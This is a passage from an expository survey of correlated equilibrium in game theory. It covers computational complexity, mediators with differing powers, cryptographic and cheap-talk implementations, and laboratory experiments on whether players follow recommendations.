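| Sums of two-player games between all pairs | fast | NP-hard |

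"Fast" means the running time grows at most like a power of the length of the description. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved the results for the compact descriptions, except the hardness result in the last row, which they credit to Bernhard von Stengel.

Their method for finding one equilibrium turns the existence proof of Hart and Schmeidler into an algorithm. It uses the ellipsoid method to search for a plan of switches whose summed gains are at least 1 at every profile, although no such plan can exist. The ellipsoid method tests one plan at a time and uses each failure to shrink the region where a solution could be. To show that a plan fails, the algorithm computes the independent stationary distributions from the existence proof, under which the plan's average gain is zero. After a manageable number of failures, these distributions are enough to rule out every plan, and by duality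 some mixture of them is a correlated equilibrium.

Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found a flaw in how the original version handles rounding, using a three-player game on which it can fail to give an exact equilibrium. Jiang and Leyton-Brown fixed the flaw in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* by using a single action profile to show that each plan fails. To find this profile, they start from the independent distributions and fix the players' actions one by one, always choosing an action that keeps the average gain at or below zero. The repaired algorithm returns an exact equilibrium that uses few profiles and is an extreme point of the polytope, but the mediator has no control over which extreme point it gets.

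The method no longer works once an aim is added, because the dual program must then find the smallest number $z$ such that, for some plan of switches, the value of every profile is at most $z$ plus the summed gains there. To reject a candidate, the algorithm must find a profile whose value exceeds this bound, and a distribution with an average gain of zero may not contain one. Even when the plan has no switches, the algorithm must decide whether any profile is worth more than $z$, which is NP-hard in many compact games.

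Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's proof for graphical games shows that finding the highest total payoff would be hard even for a mediator who could enforce any outcome, so the difficulty does not come from the incentive constraints. The proof starts from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which is satisfied if at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables holds. For each variable, one player chooses true or false and always gets 0. For each clause, one player names a variable in it and gets 1 if that variable's player chose a value that satisfies the clause. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, all clause players can get 1 at once, and nobody would want to deviate. Finding the highest total therefore determines whether the formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

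The tractable games avoid this because each player gets the same payoff in many profiles. For each player, we can group the profiles with the same payoff and use one unknown per group. The players' groups overlap, so the program also needs constraints to ensure that all the group probabilities come from one distribution. For the symmetric and tree-like games in the table, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found fast ways to check these constraints.

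Games played over several moves are harder still. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) studies a mediator that gives each player a complete plan before a game with many players begins. Deciding whether the mediator can reach a given total payoff is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it harder than NP-complete problems such as the formula puzzle. No one yet knows whether there is a fast way to find even one such equilibrium.

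When the best correlated equilibrium is too hard to compute, a mediator can still improve on an arbitrary one. It can find a correlated equilibrium with Jiang and Leyton-Brown's algorithm, add a few thousand promising profiles to that equilibrium's support, and solve the linear program with all other probabilities set to zero. If the program keeps every incentive constraint, its solution is a correlated equilibrium of the full game and is at least as good as the one the algorithm found.

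## What mediators with less or more power can implement

The mediator in the earlier sections can speak to each player privately, but it cannot act for them or punish them. A mediator that can only make public announcements achieves less, and one that players let act for them can achieve more. In Aumann's game, the highest total payoff is 5 with public announcements, 16/3 with private recommendations, and 6 with a mediator that acts for the players and punishes anyone who refuses.

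### Public announcements

With public announcements alone, a mediator can implement the mixtures of Nash equilibria (their convex hull) and nothing else.

To prove this, suppose the mediator announces message $m$ with probability $\lambda_m$, and let $\nu_m$ be the distribution of the players' actions after $m$. Everyone hears the same message, so any randomizing the players do after $m$ is independent. Each player must also be choosing a best reply to the others' strategies after $m$. So $\nu_m$ is a Nash equilibrium, and the overall distribution $\sum_m\lambda_m\nu_m$ is a mixture of Nash equilibria. Conversely, the mediator can produce any such mixture by drawing each equilibrium with its weight in the mixture and announcing the one drawn, since no player gains by deviating from a Nash equilibrium that the others are playing.

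Public announcements can produce only mixtures of Nash equilibria. An extreme point of the set of correlated equilibria is not a mixture of other correlated equilibria, so public announcements can produce it only if it is itself a Nash equilibrium. Producing any other extreme point requires private messages, and if every extreme point is a Nash equilibrium, private messages add nothing. In Aumann's game, public announcements can produce only outcomes in the triangle whose corners are the three Nash equilibria. The total payoffs at these corners are 5, 5 and 4, so no mixture of them gives a total above 5.

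This limit disappears if the players can first send private messages to the mediator. Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One Shot Public Mediated Talk*, study a deterministic mediator that receives one private message from each player and then makes a public announcement. According to the summary in Blume (2025), *Correlation through Language Games*, such a mediator can implement every correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities.

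A scheme for the crossing shows how this is possible. The three outcomes without a collision are numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each driver privately sends the mediator a random number from 0 to 2 and a random secret bit. The mediator adds the two numbers, divides by 3 and picks the outcome whose number matches the remainder. It then announces "go" or "yield" for each driver, but reverses the word if that driver's bit is 1. Each driver can decode their own recommendation but not the other's. Neither driver can change the odds of the outcomes, because the other's random number makes all three remainders equally likely.

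### Accepting or refusing in advance

If players must accept or refuse the mediator's plan before they hear a recommendation, and accepting is binding, the mediator can implement the coarse correlated equilibria introduced earlier. In these, no player $i$ gains by refusing and playing a fixed action $b_i$ while the others follow the plan:

$$\sum_{a}\mu(a)\,\bigl[u_i(a)-u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\bigr]\ \ge\ 0.$$

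If we group the terms by the recommendation $a_i$, each group is the left-hand side of the incentive constraint against switching to $b_i$ after hearing $a_i$. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. The group with $a_i=b_i$ is zero, because the player is already playing $b_i$. If the player has only two actions, one group remains, and the condition is an ordinary incentive constraint. So correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when every player has two actions, and binding acceptance doesn't let the mediator implement any more outcomes in Aumann's game.

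With three actions, slack in one incentive constraint can make up for the violation of another. Forges and Ray give this example from Moulin and Vial, who introduced the idea in 1978:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top is always better than Bottom, and Left is always better than Centre. Once Bottom and Centre are ruled out, Top is always better than Middle, and the column player then chooses Left. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore (Top, Left), which gives each player 3.

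If the mediator puts probability 1/3 on each diagonal cell, both players expect 4 from accepting and at most 8/3 from refusing, so both accept. But if they could reconsider after hearing their recommendations, a row player told to play Bottom would know that the column player had been told to play Right, and would switch to Top to get 4 instead of 2.

The mediator can do even better by leaving out (Top, Left) and tossing a fair coin between (Middle, Centre) and (Bottom, Right). Each player then expects 4.5 from accepting and at most 3.5 from refusing. Their expected payoffs sum to 9, the highest total in the table.

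In other games, even binding acceptance does not help. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, prove that a single profile $a^*$ is the only coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when there are positive weights $\gamma_i$ such that

$$\sum_i\gamma_i\,\bigl[u_i(a)-u_i(a_i^*,a_{-i})\bigr]<0\qquad\text{for every } a\ne a^*.$$

If such weights exist, any plan that sometimes uses another profile makes this sum negative on average. At least one player would then do better by refusing the plan and playing $a_i^*$. Such weights exist in the prisoner's dilemma. If the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mixed, exactly two players randomize, each over two actions, as in matching pennies.

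The earlier example, in which two firms sell at the price $12-x-y$, narrowly fails the test. With $a^*=(4,4)$ and equal weights, the sum is $-(x+y-8)^2$, which is zero whenever total output is 8. The mediator can therefore toss a coin between the outputs $(3,5)$ and $(5,3)$. But total output is 8 in every coarse correlated equilibrium, so the firms' joint profit is always 32, as in the Nash equilibrium. Forges and Ray cite other duopoly games, and games about paying for public goods, in which coarse correlated equilibria improve substantially on Nash equilibria but ordinary correlated equilibria do not improve on them.

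### A mediator that acts for the players

A mediator has more power if it can respond to a refusal. Suppose each player can hand over their choice of action or keep it. If everyone hands it over, the mediator draws a profile from $\mu$ and plays it. If only player $i$ refuses, the mediator chooses the other players' actions so as to make player $i$'s best possible payoff as low as it can:

$$v_i=\min_{\tau}\ \max_{b_i}\ \sum_{a_{-i}}\tau(a_{-i})\,u_i(b_i,a_{-i}).$$

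The mediator can implement $\mu$ exactly when each player $i$ expects a payoff of at least $v_i$ from it. In that case, no player gains by refusing. If player $i$ expects less, they will refuse, because by the minimax theorem they have a mixed strategy that secures $v_i$ whatever the others do.

In Aumann's game, $v_i$ is 1 for both drivers, because a driver who gives way always gets at least 1. If both drivers delegate, the mediator gives way for both. If only one delegates, the mediator drives on for that driver, and the other can get at most 1. So both delegate and get 3 each. The same method produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. It also lets the two firms share the highest joint profit of 36 by producing 3 each. If one firm refuses to delegate, the mediator chooses 6 for its rival, and the firm that refused earns at most 9 instead of 18.

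| What the mediator can do in Aumann's game | Highest total payoff | Lowest total payoff | Highest probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make public announcements | 5 | 4 | 1/4 |
| Send private recommendations | 16/3 | 10/3 | 1/3 |
| Bind players who accept in advance | 16/3 | 10/3 | 1/3 |
| Act for players and punish refusal | 6 | 2 | 2/3 |

The last row shows that a mediator with more power can also do more harm. It could make the drivers collide two thirds of the time and both give way the rest, and each would still get an average payoff of 1, which they could secure alone. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg are concerned with such misuse by cartels, platforms or AI agents whose aims differ from a regulator's.

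Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea of a mediator that asks players for the right to play on their behalf, and used it to find plans from which no group of players would gain by deviating together. This requirement is stricter than the one used here. A mediator may not be necessary. Celik and Peters report in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that Kalai and co-authors obtained the same set of distributions for two players who can sign contracts that depend on each other's contracts.

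With three or more players, the mediator can punish a player more severely than the others could by randomizing independently. Suppose a player loses 1 by choosing A when both others choose 0, or by choosing B when both others choose 1. If the mediator tosses one coin to pick the same action for both others, the player loses 1/2 on average with either choice. If the others randomize independently, the player can always keep the average loss to 1/4 or less.

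Payments that do not affect anyone's incentives can also make the mediator's threats ineffective. Suppose an insurer pays the row player in Aumann's game 3 whenever the column player drives on. The row player can now secure 3.5 by tossing a coin, and so refuses a plan in which both players always give way, which pays only 3. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that the coarse correlated equilibria are exactly the distributions that a punishing mediator could implement no matter which payments of this kind we add.

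In some games, even a punishing mediator is limited to a single outcome. According to their theorem, $a^*$ is the only distribution it can implement if and only if two conditions hold. First, each player can secure their payoff at $a^*$ by playing $a_i^*$. Second, for some positive weights, the weighted total payoff is lower at every other profile than at $a^*$. Any other plan would then give at least one player a lower expected payoff than they can secure.

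In their example, two drivers can each pay a parking charge or park illegally in one of $m \ge 3$ places on a circular road. An inspector starts at a random place and tickets only the first offender. With ten places and a charge of 5, the ticket must cost more than 50 for paying to be better whatever the other driver does, because an offender who parks just beyond another is caught one time in ten. But if the ticket costs more than 10, a mediator can only arrange for both to pay. If both park illegally, one of them gets a ticket that costs more than two parking charges, so at least one driver would do better by refusing the plan and paying.

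### Two players who talk to each other

Without a mediator, players may try to produce the same distribution by talking before the game. When there are only two players, both know every message that passes between them, and any coins they toss in private remain independent given those messages. The conversation therefore works like a public announcement. Vida and Forges (2011) note in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* that its outcome always lies in the convex hull of the Nash equilibria.

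Two players can choose fairly between Nash equilibria without a mediator. At the crossing, each driver says 0 or 1 at the same time. The row player goes if the numbers match, and the column player goes if they differ. As long as one of them picks 0 and 1 with equal probability, the other cannot change the odds.

Blume shows that two players can do better if they do not always understand each other. In his game, each player gets 4 if both yield and 0 if both go. If only one goes, that player gets 5 and the other gets 2. Pam, a physician, says one of two medical terms, and Leo, a lawyer, says one of two legal terms. Each understands the other's terms with probability 2/3, and neither knows whether the other has understood. The pair of terms determines who should go. A player who understands follows this rule, and a player who does not understand yields.

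A player who does not understand expects the other to yield with probability 2/3, and is then indifferent between going and yielding. This produces the no-collision distribution, with 1/3 on each cell. Each player's expected payoff is 11/3, compared with 3.5 from a fair coin toss between the pure equilibria. This one-round scheme fails with the payoffs of Aumann's game used here, because a player prefers to go when they expect the other to yield with probability above 1/2. Blume uses more elaborate conversations to obtain every correlated equilibrium of his own game.

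### Four or more players

Bárány (1992), in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune*, proved that four or more players can replace the mediator by conversation if the correlated equilibrium has rational probabilities. Talking in private lets them keep secrets from one another. If only two of them have a decision to make, the others can be helpers.

Gerardi (2002), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, explains the main idea with a simplified example. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol want to choose one of three action profiles at random, and Carol should learn only her own action.

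1. Ann shuffles the three profiles, replaces each with a random code word, and sends the coded list to Bob.
2. Bob picks a position on the list at random and sends Carol the code word he finds there.
3. Ann sends Carol a key that translates each code word into Carol's action, but not into the whole profile.

Ann does not know which position Bob picked, Bob cannot read the code, and Carol learns only her own action. The full procedure gives every player their action in a similar way.

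Bob could cheat by sending Carol the wrong code word, so Bárány has two players send each message. If the two versions differ, the receiver stops the conversation and reports the mismatch. The players then check the record of past messages, identify who cheated and hold that player to the lowest payoff they can impose. A correlated equilibrium always gives a player at least this much, so no player gains by cheating.

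In *Universal Mechanisms*, Forges (1990) extended the result to games with private information, again with at least four players. She constructed a single conversation scheme that works for all such games. Gerardi explains that the players talk before and after they learn their private information, and that the proof relies on Bárány's procedure.

Both results depend on threats that players might not carry out. Gerardi, following Ben-Porath, points out that punishing a cheat may hurt the punishers, and that a player who notices cheating may prefer to keep quiet. Gerardi's procedure requires five players and has three of them send each message. The receiver believes the majority, so one cheat can't change what the receiver believes, and nobody needs to punish.

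Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, show that four players are enough even without such threats. In their construction, the players run eleven versions of the conversation at once. One is the main version. In each of six others, a different pair cannot talk directly, and in each of the remaining four, a different player stays silent. If someone cheats in the main version, the players use the result of another version that the cheat could not affect. The players must send their final messages simultaneously, so that nobody can react to what the others reveal.

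### Two players with envelopes or encryption

Two players can achieve outcomes that plain talk can't if they have some way to hide information. Ben-Porath (1998), in *Correlation Without Mediation*, gives conditions under which players can come as close as they like to a correlated equilibrium without empty threats. Each player must have at least two different Nash equilibrium payoffs, the correlated equilibrium's probabilities must be rational numbers, and each player must expect more than in their worst Nash equilibrium. The no-collision point of Aumann's game meets these conditions, because each driver gets 8/3 there and 1 in their worst Nash equilibrium. Vida and Forges note that, for two players, the method requires objects such as urns or envelopes as well as talk.

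In one procedure that uses envelopes, the row player writes each pair of recommendations on two slips, seals the slips in separate envelopes, and shuffles the pairs. The column player picks a pair, keeps one envelope and hands the other back unopened. To discourage false slips, the row player prepares a hundred such sets, and the column player opens all but one to check. If a set is wrong, the players switch to the row player's worst Nash equilibrium. This threat is credible because no player gains by deviating alone from a Nash equilibrium.

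*A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) replaces the envelopes with encryption. For the no-collision point, the players start with a public list of the pairs (Top, Right), (Bottom, Left) and (Bottom, Right).

1. The row player encrypts every action on the list, shuffles the pairs and sends them to the column player.
2. The column player picks a pair at random and re-encrypts the row player's action, so that the row player cannot tell which pair it came from. The column player also adds a secret random number to their own encrypted action. Neither step requires the decryption key. The column player then sends both items back.
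3. The row player decrypts the first item and learns their own action. The second item decrypts to a number that looks random, which the row player returns.
4. The column player subtracts the secret number and learns their own action.

To prevent cheating, the players add zero-knowledge proofs, which let each player show the other that a step was correct without revealing anything else. Dodis and colleagues also simplify the procedure to five messages.

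They prove that two players can obtain the payoffs of any correlated equilibrium in this way if secure two-party protocols exist and the players have limited computing power. A player with unlimited computing power could decrypt the list and learn the other's action, which would make the conversation public again.

If one player is caught cheating, the other punishes them by forcing their payoff as low as possible. At the crossing, this threat is credible because the punisher gets 4 by driving on while the cheater gives way. In other games, the threat can be empty. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen prove in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* gives a protocol that avoids them for some correlated equilibria.

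Players who can put down deposits do not need private recommendations. Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, use a program on a blockchain that holds the deposits and publicly draws an action profile. After the game, each player reports whether the other complied, and a complaint destroys the other's deposit. This lets two players implement any distribution over Pareto-optimal profiles, where neither player can gain unless the other loses.

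At the crossing, a deposit of 2 from each driver is enough to support (3,3) every time, because a driver who goes instead of yielding gains 1 but loses the deposit. The program does not observe the game, so one player could threaten to file a false complaint unless the other pays. Hubáček and Yeo argue that this extortion fails when both players get the same payoff, as they do at (3,3), but they assume that players cannot hide their identities and that courts can punish extortion.

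## Whether players end up following the recommendations

The incentive constraints guarantee that each player does best by obeying if everyone else obeys, but not that everyone will obey. Players may settle on another way of responding to the same messages, and at many extreme points even a player who expects the others to obey could do just as well by disobeying.

### Other equilibria of the game with a mediator

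Suppose the mediator in Aumann's game uses the no-collision point, which puts probability 1/3 on each of (4,1), (1,4) and (3,3). Each driver then has four plans: obey, always drive on, always give way, or do the opposite of what the mediator recommends. The table gives the row player's expected payoff, and the column player's payoffs are symmetric.

| Row player's plan | Column player obeys | Column player always drives on | Column player always gives way | Column player does the opposite |
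|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Obey** | 8/3 | 2/3 | 10/3 | 4/3 |
| **Always drive on** | 8/3 | 0 | 4 | 4/3 |
| **Always give way** | 7/3 | 1 | 3 | 5/3 |
| **Do the opposite** | 7/3 | 1/3 | 11/3 | 5/3 |

It is an equilibrium for both drivers to obey the mediator, but so are three other pairs of plans. In two of them, one driver always drives on and the other always gives way. In the third, both do the opposite of what they are told, so they collide whenever the mediator tells both to give way. This produces the correlated equilibrium in which they never both give way, and each gets 5/3 instead of 8/3. In another equilibrium, both drivers ignore the mediator and each tosses a coin.

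Every game has an equilibrium in which the players ignore the mediator. If nobody else responds to the messages, a player learns nothing from a message about what the others will do, so every Nash equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium. A mediator that can only send messages therefore cannot make a distribution the unique equilibrium outcome unless that distribution is already the game's only Nash equilibrium, in which case the players do not need a mediator.

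Ray (2002), in *Multiple Equilibrium Problem and Non-Canonical Correlation Devices*, studies equilibria in which everyone does the opposite, in games of Chicken, the usual name for games like Aumann's. Let $a<b<c<d$ be a driver's payoffs from a collision, from giving way alone, from both giving way, and from driving on alone. Suppose the mediator tells both drivers to go with probability $p$, never tells both to yield, and splits the remaining probability equally. Obeying and doing the opposite are both equilibria if $p$ is at most

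$$\min\left\{\frac{d-c}{(d-c)+2(b-a)},\ \frac{b-a}{(b-a)+2(d-c)}\right\}.$$

Both fractions are 1/3 in Aumann's game. Here the players gain if everyone disobeys, so a mediator that wants this distribution for its own reasons can't count on them to follow its recommendations.

Ray shows that different messages can sometimes solve this problem. In one example, doing the opposite of what the mediator recommends is an equilibrium because a driver told to go thinks there is only a 1/4 chance that the other was told to go too. Ray's mediator replaces some of the safe recommendations with a message from which each player knows exactly what the other will do. When the column player is still told to go, the chance that the row player was also told to go is now 1/3. Obeying is still a best reply, but doing the opposite no longer is.

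This cannot work in Aumann's game, where driving on is better than giving way exactly when the other driver is more likely to give way than to drive on. If both drivers reverse their responses to every message in an equilibrium, each driver's better action also reverses, so the reversed responses are an equilibrium too, whatever messages the mediator uses.

### Can a mechanism rule out the other equilibria?

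A designer with more power than a mediator might avoid the problem. Kar and colleagues consider a designer who knows that the game is Chicken but does not know its payoffs, and who has a rule that assigns a correlated equilibrium to each possible set of payoffs. The designer uses a mechanism that collects a message from each player and then carries out a distribution over the game's four cells. The aim is full implementation, meaning that every Nash equilibrium of a single mechanism gives the distribution that the rule assigns to the actual payoffs.

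Eric Maskin proved that full implementation is possible only if the rule satisfies a condition called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the rule picks $\mu$, and then the payoffs change, but every distribution that a player ranked no higher than $\mu$ still ranks no higher for that player. The condition requires the rule to still pick $\mu$. If $\mu$ was an equilibrium outcome of the mechanism before the change, no player could reach a distribution they preferred to $\mu$ by changing their message. This is still true after the change, so $\mu$ is still an equilibrium outcome, and full implementation requires the rule to pick it.

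Aumann's game shows why the condition fails. Suppose the rule picks the no-collision point in this game. If every payoff except the zeros for a collision then falls by 1/2, a driver gets 3.5 for going alone, 2.5 if both yield, and 0.5 for yielding alone. A driver told to yield now obeys only if the other is at least twice as likely to go as to yield, so the probability that both yield can be at most 1/5. The rule must pick a distribution $\nu$ that satisfies this limit.

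Restoring the 1/2 raises the expected payoff of $\nu$ by the full 1/2 for both drivers, because $\nu$ never leads to a collision, and no other distribution gains more. Every distribution that ranked no higher than $\nu$ therefore still ranks no higher, so monotonicity requires the rule to pick $\nu$ in Aumann's game. But the rule picks the no-collision point, where both yield with probability 1/3.

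Kar and colleagues prove this for every rule that assigns probability zero to a collision and positive probability to each of the other three outcomes, in Chicken games where the total payoff is highest when both players yield. The abstract of the published version, *A difficulty in implementing correlated equilibrium distributions* (Kar, Ray and Serrano, 2010), extends the claim to any particular correlated equilibrium distribution. This is too broad, because a fair coin toss between the two pure equilibria is a correlated equilibrium in every Chicken game, and a mechanism can implement it by tossing the coin regardless of what the players say.

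The theorem depends on the designer not knowing the payoffs. A designer who knew them and could impose outcomes would draw from the desired distribution. Kar and colleagues note that, even without that knowledge, general theorems guarantee a mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes are as close as we like to the rule's choice. They leave open whether a mechanism with several stages might also work if players never make empty threats. The universal mechanisms of Bárány and Forges avoid the difficulty by implementing the whole set of correlated equilibria, but the designer can't control which one the players choose.

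### Why extreme points are fragile

At every extreme point with more than one action profile in its support, some player is indifferent between following some recommendation and deviating from it, because the uniqueness test requires some incentive constraints to hold with equality. At the no-collision point, each driver is indifferent after being told to give way.

A small mistake about the payoffs can therefore give players a reason to disobey. If driving on alone is worth 4.01 instead of 4 and the other driver obeys, a driver told to give way expects 2 from obeying and 2.005 from driving on. The set of correlated equilibria has hardly changed, since both drivers can still yield with probability up to 33.1%, but the 33.3% that the mediator announced is now too high.

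Doubts about the other driver have the same effect. Suppose the row player expects the column player to obey "drive on" 95% of the time and "give way" 99% of the time. A row player told to give way then believes the column player will give way with probability $\tfrac12(0.05)+\tfrac12(0.99)=0.52$, and does better by driving on.

The mediator can fix this by moving slightly inward, which means mixing in some weight on a plan that players strictly prefer to follow. At the crossing, that plan is a fair coin toss between (4,1) and (1,4). If it gets weight $\lambda$, the total payoff falls by $\lambda/3$:

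| Probabilities of (4,1), (1,4), (3,3) | Weight $\lambda$ on the coin toss | Total payoff if both obey | Rise in the payoff from driving on alone that the plan can tolerate | Chance of the other driver ignoring the mediator that the plan can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 5.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 35%, 35%, 30% | 10% | 5.30 | 0.17 | 7% |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 40% | 5.20 | 1 | 25% |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 100% | 5.00 | any | 50% |

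The last column allows for the worst case, in which a driver who ignores the mediator always does whatever makes disobedience most attractive. Giving up 2.5% of the total payoff is enough to keep the plan working when each driver ignores the mediator a quarter of the time.

The same method works in any elementary game, with a loss proportional to the weight on the strict equilibrium. In other games, some ties are unavoidable. In matching pennies, for example, every recommendation leaves the player indifferent. However, small payoff changes move the equilibrium only slightly, because it is unique.

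The other equilibria remain even when players have strict incentives to follow the recommendations. With probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, a driver who expects the other driver to do the opposite of every recommendation strictly prefers to do the opposite too.

### Experiments with recommendations

*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2006) tried to implement a correlated equilibrium of Chicken by privately recommending an action to each player. If both players gave way, each got 39. If only one drove on, that player got 48 and the other got 9. If both drove on, each got 3. The mediator recommended each of the two outcomes where only one player drives on with probability 37.5%, and recommended that both give way with probability 25%. A player told to give way therefore had an expected payoff of 21 whether or not they obeyed, assuming the other player obeyed.

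*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reports that subjects followed about 80% of the recommendations. Compliance was higher when subjects played against robots that always obeyed, whether or not another person received the robot's earnings. Cason and Sharma therefore attribute the disobedience to doubts about what the other player would do rather than to concern for the other's payoff. Duffy and Feltovich interpret the same experiment as also showing some role for social preferences and simple mistakes.

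Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people follow a mediator's recommendations because they form an equilibrium or because they promise high payoffs. Their 192 subjects, mostly undergraduates, each played 20 rounds of Chicken with recommendations and 20 without, against changing opponents. Each player got 7 if both gave way and 0 if neither did. If only one gave way, that player got 3 and the other got 9. The instructions used neutral labels for the actions, gave the probabilities of the mediator's recommendations and made clear that following them was optional.

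| Recommendations | Both drive on, one drives on, both give way | Payoff each if all obey | "Drive on" followed | "Give way" followed | Average payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0%, 67%, 33% | 6.33 | 73.5% | 73.2% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 0%, 100%, 0% | 6.00 | 56.7% | 77.7% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 20%, 80%, 0% | 4.80 | 47.7% | 63.1% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 0%, 20%, 80% | 6.80 | 51.1% | 60.8% | 5.35 |
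| None | – | – | – | – | 5.39 |

The good, Nash and bad recommendations are correlated equilibria and give players a strict incentive to obey if others do. The very good recommendations are not an equilibrium, because a player told to give way would rather drive on. Players who ignored the mediator and played the mixed Nash equilibrium would match "drive on" 40% of the time and "give way" 60% of the time by chance. Subjects followed the good and Nash recommendations clearly more often than that. With the very good recommendations, they followed "drive on" only 23% of the time in the last five rounds.

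Other players' disobedience explains much of this pattern. Driving on is better only if the opponent gives way more than 60% of the time. At the compliance rates in the table, the opponent of a player who received the bad recommendation to drive on gave way about 59.5% of the time, so the player had nothing to gain by obeying. With the good recommendations, the opponent gave way 73% of the time after "drive on" and 50% of the time after "give way", so both were worth following.

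The bad recommendations thus failed because too few people followed them, although each player would have had a reason to follow them if the others had. Under both the bad and the very good recommendations, outcome frequencies did not differ significantly from those in the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which players ignore the messages. Forges and Ray summarize the experiment as showing that people follow recommendations from a correlated equilibrium and learn to ignore other recommendations. This overlooks that the bad recommendations also come from a correlated equilibrium.

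Average earnings did not differ significantly between the four kinds of recommendation. There were only four sessions of each kind, so the main tests of compliance could not give a p-value below 0.0625. A referee suggested that people may find some odds easier to work with. Under the good and Nash recommendations, the chance that the opponent heard a given message is always 0, 1/2 or 1, while the other two involve thirds or ninths.

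### What makes people more or less willing to obey

Forges and Ray describe a 2024 experiment by Bone and colleagues that removed several of these complications. Each player got 14 if both gave way and 2 if both drove on. If only one drove on, that player got 17 and the other got 11. The mediator chose each of the three outcomes without a collision with probability 1/3. If the opponent obeys, following either recommendation gives an expected payoff 3 higher than disobeying. Even so, subjects followed "give way" 75% of the time and "drive on" only 65% of the time.

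The two recommendations are equally attractive only if the opponent is certain to obey. Doubt about the opponent can weaken the incentive to follow one much more than the other. For a player told to drive on, obeying is worthwhile only if the opponent gives way at least 75% of the time, and opponents gave way about that often. A player told to give way faced an opponent who gave way only about 55% of the time, so obeying was clearly better.

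Other experiments that Forges and Ray review identify further obstacles:

- **Unequal payoffs.** In games where players want to meet but prefer different places, Anbarci and colleagues found that people obey less when the two equilibria split the payoffs more unequally, or when disobeying costs less.
- **Coded messages.** Duffy, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Coordination via correlation*, studied the same kind of game. More subjects coordinated when the messages named actions than when they were codes whose meaning the players had to work out, especially when opponents changed.
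- **Binding acceptance.** Georgalos and colleagues offered subjects a coarse correlated equilibrium with higher payoffs than the only Nash equilibrium. Fewer than 10% of pairs accepted it, although about 70% of subjects accepted a similar lottery when the choice was theirs alone.

In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) put subjects in the mediator's position and gave them five attempts to design recommendations for robots that obeyed only when it was in the robots' interest. Subjects earned money only if the robots followed every recommendation, and earned more if the worse-off robot got a higher payoff. In two versions of Chicken, 93% and 96% of subjects found a correlated equilibrium, but only 18% and 30% found the best one. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% found the best one, because many kept recommending cooperation. Since the players were robots,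 the experiment measures people's understanding of the incentive constraints but not their trust in each other.

### Correlated play without a mediator

People who play the same game repeatedly may learn to correlate their actions on their own. A player's regret for choosing action $j$ instead of $k$ is how much more they would have earned by choosing $k$ in every past round in which they chose $j$. If nobody has positive regret, the frequencies of past play satisfy the incentive constraints and so form a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that if all players switch actions with probabilities proportional to their regret, the frequencies converge to the set of correlated equilibria, though not necessarily to a particular point in it.

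Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*, tested this with 274 subjects in 24 online sessions. Pairs played the same game for 50 periods and then changed partners. Some subjects saw what they would have earned from the alternative action, and others saw only what each action had actually earned them. Some also saw their own payoff table and their partner's choices. One of the games was a version of Chicken with the same incentive constraints as Aumann's game. Over the last 30 periods, the frequencies were:

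| Information shown | Both drive on | One drives on | Both give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the alternative would have earned | 7% | 40%, 45% | 7% |
| What each action did earn | 12% | 22%, 27% | 39% |
| What the alternative would have earned, with table and partner's choices | 17% | 12%, 14% | 58% |
| What each action did earn, with table and partner's choices | 23% | 18%, 16% | 44% |

Only the frequencies in the top row form a correlated equilibrium, and they are close to a lottery over the two pure Nash equilibria. Friedman and colleagues note that the second row comes closest to the no-collision point. But in that row, both players gave way together more often than either drove on alone, which violates the incentive constraints. An average of correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium, so at least some pairs were not playing one. In the last two rows, players gave way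 together even more often, probably because they would meet the same partner again.

The results were more favourable in a game equivalent, up to relabelling and a change of units, to Shapley's three-by-three game with $k=-1$. Its only Nash equilibrium puts 1/3 of the probability on the diagonal, where both players do badly, and gives each player an expected payoff of 100. The correlated equilibrium that avoids the diagonal gives each 150. Without a mediator, subjects landed on the diagonal only 15% to 22% of the time, which implies average payoffs of about 117 to 128. However, a mediator who wants a particular distribution cannot rely on players to find it.

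### How far the evidence goes

Players follow roughly two thirds to four fifths of recommendations when these form a correlated equilibrium that they find attractive. This changes how people play, but doesn't produce the distribution that the mediator announced. At the crossing, a mediator that expects players to ignore a quarter of its recommendations would do better to announce 40%, 40% and 20% than equal thirds.

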